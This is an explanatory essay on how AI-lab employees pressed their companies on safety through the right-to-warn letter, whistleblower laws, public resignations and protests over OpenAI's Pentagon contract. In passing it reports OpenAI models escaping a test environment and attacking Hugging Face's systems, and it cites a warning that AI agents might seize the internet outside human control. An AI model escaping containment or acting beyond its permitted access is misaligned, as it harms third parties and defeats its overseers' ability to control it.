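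Google's 7 is generous, because DeepMind's existing contracts still had a lifelong non-disparagement clause in late 2026, more than two years after one of its researchers signed the letter. A contract can exempt safety reports and still ban criticism in general, and someone unsure which rule applies may well keep quiet. OpenAI dropped its clause within days because the press had found it, but DeepMind faced no similar scrutiny until Sofia Liguori resigned and publicised its clause.

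The early concession may have weakened the letter. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the group for free, thought that Altman's apology and the return of Kokotajlo's equity had reduced public interest in the contracts. The bidding model predicts this, because OpenAI had removed most of the harm it faced by granting the demand that everyone could understand. The signatories then had less leverage to ask for three more complicated things.

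### Did the signatories warn of anything?

Kristian Hammond, who directs a centre for AI safety at Northwestern University, was disappointed by the right-to-warn letter. In *The Open Letter*, he wrote that he had expected a warning about bias, misinformation and loss of control over AI, but had found a complaint about contracts. He told the signatories to speak out and accept the loss, because they were smart people who would always find other work.

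Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also found the accusations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. But Microsoft denied the claim and then admitted it was true, according to the letter to Altman published by Senator Warren's office (2024). The company had tested the model in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it.

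Platformer suggested that the signatories could not say more because of other agreements they had signed. Kokotajlo had kept his freedom to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined. Barnes thought confidentiality agreements were a bigger obstacle than the ban on criticism, which mattered only for criticism based on public information. She said researchers also kept quiet because companies could make life harder for them or their colleagues, and because they wanted to be neutral experts. If she is right, OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism, its most embarrassing restriction, but kept the confidentiality agreements that protected its secrets.

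Hammond was right that the public learned little about AI from the letter, but it was still a better basis for negotiation than the letter he wanted. Unlike "loss of control", deleting a clause or opening a hotline is something an executive can concede and lawmakers can require.

### Why whistleblower law did not cover them

The signatories said that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it concerns illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. An engineer who reports accounting fraud can point to a broken law, but one who reports that her company is about to release a dangerous model after a week of testing may not be able to.

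*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes US whistleblower law as a patchwork. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Rules for private companies mostly concern particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws require a legal violation. The paper gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told the government.

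Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024), thinks the signatories were too pessimistic. About 45 states, including California, recognise public policy exceptions to an employer's freedom to fire people, and he believes these should cover a valid warning of catastrophe. He may be right, but an employee who relies on this argument has to risk her job and then persuade a court, so it offers little reassurance when she is deciding whether to speak.

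### From the letter to the law

On 1 July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. These terms might have broken an existing law that forbids companies to obstruct people from reporting to the SEC. The SEC has not announced any action.

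Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman on 8 August, asking how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and which document would prevail if the employee handbook contradicted a contract. The last question concerned the weakness in OpenAI's concessions, because the company can promise protection in a handbook and then rewrite it whenever it likes. Members of Congress cannot compel an answer by letter, but when OpenAI replied to a July letter from five senators, it disclosed that it had voided the clauses for everyone.

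The main legal protections differ in what they cover:

| Protection | What staff can report | What or whom it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | Possible violations of securities law | Dangers that break no securities law | In force before 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 itself | Smaller dangers, contractors, and staff whose jobs do not involve safety risks | In force since January 2026 |
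| EU AI Act channel | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Dangers the Act does not regulate | Open since November 2025 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Violations of law and substantial, specific dangers to the public | Warnings given straight to the press | Not passed |

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, has the clearest link to the letter. A group of academics convened by Governor Gavin Newsom referred to the signatories' demands in its report, and legislators built on that report. The link is still loose, because SB 1047, an earlier California bill that some AI staff supported, already had whistleblower provisions. SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger she reasonably believes exists, and the employer carries more of the burden of proof if she alleges retaliation. The largest developers must also give covered staff an anonymous way to report internally.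 That requirement turns part of the letter's second principle into a level-five commitment, for Google as well as OpenAI.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened the safeguards. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Either way, concerns like hers would probably fall below the law's threshold.

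The European Union's AI Act requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who sees her company neglecting this duty can report it anonymously to the EU's AI Office as a breach of the law. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act, including contractors and former staff. It can also protect those who go to the press after official channels have failed to act, a protection close to the letter's fourth principle. An engineer in San Francisco can also report to the AI Office, but European law will do little to protect her if her employer fires her.

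#### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. His office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cites AI companies' restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as the reason. The bill would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI companies, protect former as well as current staff, and stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. A whistleblower who lost her job could win reinstatement and double back pay. Had the bill been law in 2024, Kokotajlo could have taken his concerns to Congress without worrying about his contract, but it would not have given him the right to share confidential information with the public, which the letter asked for.

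The bill has supporters in both parties, and 22 organisations endorsed it in June 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A year later it was still in the committee that first received it, as Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows. So in June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, now with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had only got through committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

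Trahan, who had signed the 2024 letter to Altman, took a third approach with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Their draft Great American AI Act has a section against retaliation but would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, staff in California could gain a federal protection and lose a state one. Any of these proposals that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

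## What happens when safety staff leave in public?

Most signers of the right-to-warn letter had already left their companies. When a safety researcher resigns in public, the company always has one fewer internal critic. Outsiders may also learn something new, or the company may lose something it wanted to keep.

The table lists the main cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, with what followed each departure, whether or not the departure caused it.

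| Departure | What the person asked for | What followed within six months | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | More computing power and priority for safety | OpenAI dissolved his team and set up a safety committee | Mostly against |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Nothing from OpenAI | OpenAI dissolved his team | Against his team's work |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing specific | No visible response | None |
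| Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI, July 2026 | Nothing in public | OpenAI divided up its work on catastrophic risks, then paused some model work | Unclear |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Possibly a temporary ban on improving models | Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace without a halt | Partly for |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | A more careful culture | Only two months have passed | Too early to say |

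### Leaving to start a rival

Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to form the company in 2021, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recalls, and they have long presented it as the more safety-minded of the two. They complained little about OpenAI in public at the time, so outsiders learned little from their exit. But their departure later hurt OpenAI more than any resignation letter has, because Anthropic is now its main competitor. Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public.

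Anthropic's founders also made it easier for others to leave OpenAI. A safety researcher unhappy there could now do similar work at a company that wanted it done. Jan Leike and John Schulman both went to Anthropic in 2024. Having somewhere to go made a threat to leave OpenAI more believable, but it also let the people most troubled by the company give up on it sooner, as Hirschman would have predicted. OpenAI has also hired from Anthropic, bringing in Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026 to run the team that assessed catastrophic risks.

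It is much less clear that a second company made AI development safer. When he resigned, Coxon wrote that Anthropic understood the stakes but was "locked in a race to get there first", because its people believed nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, the founders left one company that worried them and added another competitor to the race. Their defenders can reply that a cautious rival gives customers, staff and lawmakers something to compare OpenAI with. Both could be true, and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic.

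### The departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Both leaders left in May 2024, in the same week that OpenAI's exit contracts became a scandal.

Only Leike left in protest, although newspapers often describe his and Sutskever's departures as a joint protest. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever had helped to remove Sam Altman as chief executive the previous November, but he said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. He then founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

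Leike's complaint was useful to outsiders, who already knew he had been promised computing power and now heard from him that his team was short of it. OpenAI could have settled the complaint by giving the team more computing power, but it dissolved the team instead. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports that some members moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects.

Eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI announced a safety and security committee to make recommendations on critical decisions across all its projects. Altman sat on the committee until September, when OpenAI gave it the authority to delay launches. Its chair was then Zico Kolter, a professor of AI security who had joined the board in August. The committee is an internal procedure, level two on the concession scale, and the September changes improved it. The departures probably hastened this concession,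 though the contract scandal and senators' questions that summer added pressure. It did not address Leike's complaint that his research team was short of computing power.

#### How many left, and why

Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that by August 2024, about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 at OpenAI who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he said. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

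That count is an outside estimate, since Kokotajlo had left in April, and he said he could not speak for everyone's reasons. Schulman is on the list of leavers, but he wished OpenAI well, and Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as confident that his old teams would "continue to thrive without me". Others clearly had grievances. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying departments had more and more say over what was fit to publish. OpenAI repeated its reply to the right-to-warn letter.

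Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, also left in October. He said he wanted to be independent and publish more freely, and added that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI. He did not ask OpenAI to change anything in return for staying. The company dissolved his AGI readiness team when he left.

The safety researchers left one at a time and mostly without conditions, whereas the 747 employees who threatened to leave in November 2023 named their conditions first, would have gone together, and never had to leave. Under the bargaining rule, a person who has already left adds nothing to what the company would lose by refusing, because the company has already lost that person and cannot undo the loss by giving way. A resignation can only influence the next decision if executives think other people will follow.

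The Superalignment team was also small compared with the company, so OpenAI could lose 14 safety researchers and still ship products. Some of their work mattered most for models that did not exist yet. An executive who doubted that such models were near would have seen little harm in losing the researchers.

### OpenAI's safety leaders in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter that warned of a world in peril but made no specific accusation against the company. The same week, the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and objected in the *New York Times* to advertising in ChatGPT. The press treated the two departures as part of one exodus, though their reasons differed. Caitlin Kalinowski of OpenAI and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind later left over a separate issue, military contracts.

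OpenAI then lost several people who ran its safety work. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July as the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* also reports the departures of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, who had argued in 2024 that safety staff would lose their colleagues' trust because of the right-to-warn letter.

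None of the four is on record as leaving in protest, and many others were leaving at the same time. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a count of twelve executives who had left OpenAI that year, including one who stepped down because of a chronic illness and one who wanted to start something new. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the four safety leaders who left that summer were objecting, were tired, or had better offers, and any objection they did have was wasted because they did not voice it publicly.

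#### What happened to the Preparedness team

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

A spokesperson told The Next Web that OpenAI had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior people in existing teams each handle one kind of risk, so the dispute is largely over whether they still make up a team. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on AI that improves itself.

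The company called the change streamlining. There is a reasonable case for it, since warnings sent to a central team can be forgotten, and specialists who work beside the engineers may catch problems earlier. But nobody outside the company knows who now makes the overall judgement about a model. When Preparedness made that judgement, a regulator or an employee could identify the team responsible and ask why.

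Preparedness was the third safety group that OpenAI had broken up in just over two years, after Superalignment and AGI readiness. OpenAI broke up the earlier two when their leaders left. Scandinaro did not leave, which shows that OpenAI can reorganise a safety team without a resignation.

#### The August pause

In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the level of cyber ability that the company's own rules call critical. It slowed the release, and on 18 August it paused some other model work. This is a single decision, level three on the concession scale.

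Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, the departures won a concession, because executives paused to prevent more of them. But Freedman is an outsider, and OpenAI had other reasons to pause. Its models had just broken into another company, House Democrats were demanding answers, and its own framework required some response once a model might be critical. The departures may have made the decision easier without being the reason for it.

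A company that fears departures can also pay people to stay, as in the worked example of the research leader. In one week of June 2026, DeepMind lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Employees quoted in Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) attributed the wave of departures to aggressive offers, frustration at being behind, and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. Google had given some staff large retention and equity bonuses.

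### The resignation that 169 million people saw

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob*, a software blogger's account of the affair (paddo, 2026), reports that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's.

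Coxon worked on pretraining (the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data) rather than safety, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he gained nothing from promoting the company. He still held equity in OpenAI. Sceptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* had an interview with him ready before he posted, which shows that he planned the publicity but has no bearing on whether he was right.

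He disclosed no secrets or incidents. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His claim that people who build AI think it could kill everyone was also familiar, since the companies' leaders had said similar things for years.

The new information came from Anthropic researchers who had not resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI act as people intend), replied in public that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's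 account broadly accurate. paddo thinks these replies explain Coxon's enormous audience. In 2024 few of the people still at OpenAI had backed Leike so bluntly. paddo's explanation is a guess, but it does explain why Leike's post reached far fewer people, even though he was more senior and his complaint was more specific.

#### What Anthropic conceded

Coxon wrote that the remedy might need costly steps, "such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that private companies should not decide these things alone. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports that he warned in the essay that large groups of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months. The next day he told CNN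 that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

They agreed about the danger, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan left Anthropic to set its own pace while outside evaluators watched. The essay counts as a statement (level one), and the use of outside evaluators counts as a procedure (level two). Anthropic put that procedure into practice in October by giving six people from the testing organisation METR access much like an employee's.

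It is hard to credit Coxon with the direction of this policy, because the leading companies had already signed a joint letter about pacing by August. He may have affected its date and tone. He also made Amodei's position look moderate, since a slower pace is a small request compared with a ban. This is the radical flank effect, except that management wrote the moderate proposal itself, as it did at Polaroid.

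Coxon had more effect on politicians, at least at first. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, calling for urgent action within three days. House Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the issue as urgent, and the House had four working days left before the elections. One senior Democrat said privately that Coxon was wrong and that people with such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits him with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill, though Senator Bernie Sanders had been drafting his own bill for a pause before Coxon posted.

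Coxon was also due to testify to New York's city council on 5 October, alongside representatives of the big AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A former employee can accept such an invitation without asking a manager. Anthropic lost very little internal criticism when he left, because he had been there only a short time, in a job with no say over safety.

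### The case for staying

The argument for staying begins with trust, which Amanda Askell has given as the reason colleagues at Anthropic included her in launch discussions. Unlike a former employee, an insider sees a plan while it can still change, and someone who leaves may be replaced by a person who asks fewer questions.

Demis Hassabis has stayed inside a company to influence it for longer than almost anyone. He remained at Google after it bought DeepMind in 2014, and he defended the company when it dropped its ban on AI for weapons. In August 2026 he stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and told staff he wanted to "help influence what is to come to the best of my ability". Engineers told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from him for some time, and some wondered whether it would eventually phase him out. Google says his role has expanded.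 Either way, the company decides how much influence a senior position carries, and it can move decisions elsewhere.

David Robinson is a harder case for anyone who thinks safety staff should leave early. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 of its launches. On 3 October 2026 he wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care, and that the work needed the rigour of a nuclear plant. He also gave an interview on American public radio, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

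People listened to Robinson because of his long service, and someone who resigns at the first disagreement cannot send the same signal. Matias (2026), who knows Robinson, called him one of the most pragmatic people he had met, and wrote that others need to notice when such a person decides a problem is too deep to solve from inside.

But the same years also show how silence erodes credibility. Each report drew on Robinson's work to describe a model's safety to the public, but readers couldn't know what its lead author thought of the company's pace, or when he had begun to think it. Now that he has said so, they may wonder about all twelve reports. Safety staff who stay and keep quiet make the company look more credible, and the longer they do so, the more awkward it becomes to distance themselves from it.

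His complaint is also hard to meet with a concession. An executive can restore a computing budget, as Leike wanted, but can't make a culture careful by signing a document. Complaints about culture invite answers like OpenAI's, which was that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

#### Staying and speaking

Hubinger's reply to Coxon suggests that safety staff can escape the dilemma by staying and saying publicly what they think. This worked for him at Anthropic, though the company's chief executive was about to say something similar.

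Speaking out looks riskier at OpenAI. On 9 October, six days after Robinson's essay, the company confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

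The public evidence does not settle who is right. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three fired researchers asked the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in, and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR, to work inside the company. The agreements matched the researchers' first request, but OpenAI had promised this before it fired them. The researchers also feared that colleagues would now be more careful about what they said, and an announcement can do little about that.

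### Who is left

Every departure also changes the workforce that remains. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are seriously worried about its safety. Each year 30 percent of the worried employees and 10 percent of the others leave, and the company replaces them all. One in ten of the new hires is worried.

| | Worried employees | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 20% |
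| After one year | 154 | 15% |
| After two years | 121 | 12% |
| After three years | 97 | 10% |

With these invented numbers, the worried group shrinks by half in three years, although nobody has changed their mind or been fired. Even if a fifth of the new employees were also worried, the group's share of staff would fall to about 13 percent. The next petition would get fewer signatures, and executives could truthfully say that most of their staff are content.

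Departures can also shift opinion among the staff who remain. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority and people's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view at a company, and that it is no surprise when a company concludes that its own victory would be good for humanity. An employee may keep quiet about worries that were ordinary in a team of 30 but seem eccentric in a team of 16.

No outsider has measured this effect at an AI company, and the opposite can also happen. Coxon's departure prompted Hubinger and the others to speak up, perhaps because it was easier once someone else had taken the risk. A departure is most likely to encourage others to speak when it is public and the people who remain feel safe enough to respond. Heidecke gave no reason for leaving, so colleagues had nothing to agree with.

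Employees have the most leverage before they leave. A group of safety researchers whom the company needs for its next launch could privately tell executives what would make them stay, set a deadline, and publish the request if the company missed it. They would keep their votes, their place in meetings and their access while the company decided. The researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 had that chance when there were 30 of them.

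## Why did OpenAI amend its Pentagon contract in 2026 while Google held firm?

On Friday 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. By Monday it had asked the Pentagon for limits on surveillance. Google accepted a similar deal with looser limits in late April and defended it when employees objected. Far more people had signed protests at Google than at OpenAI, so the number of signatures cannot explain the difference.

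### The demand for any lawful use

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed deals worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI for prototypes of AI tools. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which Biddle obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The planned uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting". In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to move the models onto its classified networks, and it insisted on contract wording that would let it put the models to "any lawful use".

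Anthropic objected because American law does not outright forbid the two uses it had ruled out, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that strike without a person's approval. Government agencies can buy phone locations and browsing records from commercial data brokers, and an AI model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. No law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

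Defence officials said they did not plan to conduct mass surveillance or rush autonomous weapons into service. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, they mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security, particularly during a technological race with China. They also worried that Anthropic might raise questions about a use at a critical moment, which Anthropic denied.

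Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its limits. When it refused, the government cancelled its contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk. That designation is meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and the government had previously applied it only to foreign companies. Anthropic sued, and by late 2026 it had won one ruling on the label and lost another.

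### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Employees at Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter the day before the deadline. They asked the leaders of both companies to put aside their differences and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers, who worked at neither company, checked that each signatory was a current employee and let people withhold their names, which about half did, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

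The letter mainly argued that a company that refused alone would be punished and lose the contract to a rival, so each had a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms if it expected the others to. The signatories accused the Pentagon of exploiting this with a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". If OpenAI and Google had held out with Anthropic, the Pentagon would have been left with xAI, which had accepted its terms that week. But xAI's Grok model was not seen as a full replacement for Anthropic's Claude.

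Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the open letter on 27 February. Engadget soon counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the eventual total close to a thousand. But OpenAI made its own deal a day after the letter appeared, so roughly half of the signatories were asking for a joint refusal that had already collapsed.

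On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief, which offers a court the views of people outside the case. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They signed in a personal capacity and asked nothing of their own employers. The best-known signatory was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

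### OpenAI's weekend

Before Altman made a weak deal with the Pentagon, he had already made such a deal harder to defend. On the evening of 26 February he told staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and also wanted humans involved in high-stakes automated decisions. He said he still hoped to supply the military's classified systems. OpenAI reached an agreement to do so the next day, hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed.

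OpenAI defended the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The contract let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI argued its red lines would hold anyway, because it would run the models only in the cloud and not on equipment such as drones, keep control of its own safety software, and involve employees with security clearances in the work. It also said it wanted to calm the dispute and had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

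Critics found little in the published contract terms that went beyond existing law. OpenAI's customers could also respond immediately. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store for the first time, and someone chalked criticism on the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) also reports dissent among staff. Research scientist Aidan McLaughlin posted publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it, and some employees wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and tell worried colleagues what they found.

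Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions on X, then asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the AI companies, to rework the contract. On Monday 2 March he told staff that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed to announce the deal and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

### What the new language covers

The amendment deals almost entirely with surveillance.

| Use | Terms of 27 February | Added on 2 March | What remains open |
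|---|---|---|---|
| Watching Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as existing law defines it | No intentional domestic surveillance | Data on Americans that the military collects incidentally |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking or monitoring with such data | Whether analysing data the military already holds counts |
| Intelligence agencies | No stated exclusion | Excluded until they sign a new agreement, according to OpenAI | Whether other units could run tasks for them |
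| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | Nothing | Weapons that law and policy allow |

The word "intentionally" worries surveillance lawyers because American agencies usually describe their collection of Americans' data as incidental to some other aim. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users, whose location data the US Special Operations Command bought. If only one percent of the users were American, the military would have acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans without targeting any of them. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law at George Washington University, thought the government could "drive a truck through" the word "intentionally", though she agreed that the new language was better.

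The government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. If that reading applies here, an analyst could ask an OpenAI model to pick out individuals from a purchased database without breaking the contract. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, raised the possibility that "tracking" and "monitoring" require watching someone over time, in which case a single query about who attended a particular mosque might count as neither.

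OpenAI announced the exclusion of intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) without publishing a clause that contains it. The exclusion would be valuable because these agencies have the widest surveillance powers. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein told The Intercept (2026) that a real exclusion would be in the contract, not in a tweet.

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the surveillance language a significant improvement but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. OpenAI argues that its cloud-only agreement guards against these because a weapon would need the model on board to act on its own. That restriction covers only one kind of weapon, and would not stop the military from using a model in the cloud to help choose targets for people to approve.

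#### Did anyone sign it?

On 3 March people familiar with the agreement told Mills that the two sides had settled on the new language but had not formally signed it. In July Warren was still requesting the full text from the Pentagon and asking whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were the same as those of 28 February. She wrote that the Pentagon had told Congress only that it could use the companies' technology on classified systems for all "lawful operational use".

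Outsiders can't be confident about the March language, because even the government's own lawyer seemed unsure which text the government had signed in February. Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's prototype contract in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI had agreed to a version with the same number. OpenAI says the text Biddle received was a draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the final contract doesn't contain it. But Biddle had requested only final contracts, and a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then told him hours later to disregard the confirmation.

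Assuming OpenAI did sign, the amendment falls between levels four and five on the concession scale. OpenAI could sue over a breach, which makes the clause stronger than a company policy. The customers and employees who wanted the clause could not sue, and they would have trouble learning of a breach on a classified network. OpenAI and the Pentagon could also agree to change the clause without telling anyone.

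### How much did OpenAI's staff matter?

OpenAI amended its contract within three days, so only events up to 2 March can have caused the change. Demonstrators displayed mock killer robots outside the Capitol on 6 March, after the amendment. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, also appears to have resigned after the amendment. She said that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

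The amendment's content is not strong evidence of employee influence either. Staff who signed the joint letter wanted limits on both surveillance and autonomous weapons, but OpenAI obtained new wording only on surveillance. The most useful addition, on commercially acquired data, matches a guarantee that Anthropic had reportedly sought in its own Pentagon talks. Employees also asked for independent lawyers to review the full contract. This request was the most clearly their own, but it had no visible result, and as of May OpenAI had published only part of the contract.

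Employees probably mattered more through Altman's memo, which promised them specific red lines on the day their colleagues began signing the joint letter. The promise reached the press almost immediately, so critics could quote it when the contract fell short. Polaroid's promise not to sell to South Africa's government had left it open to similar criticism. Altman also explained the amendment to his staff before posting the explanation on X. Customers and outside critics most likely forced the change, while the staff made it harder for Altman to wait for the anger to pass.

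### Alex Turner's attempt at Google

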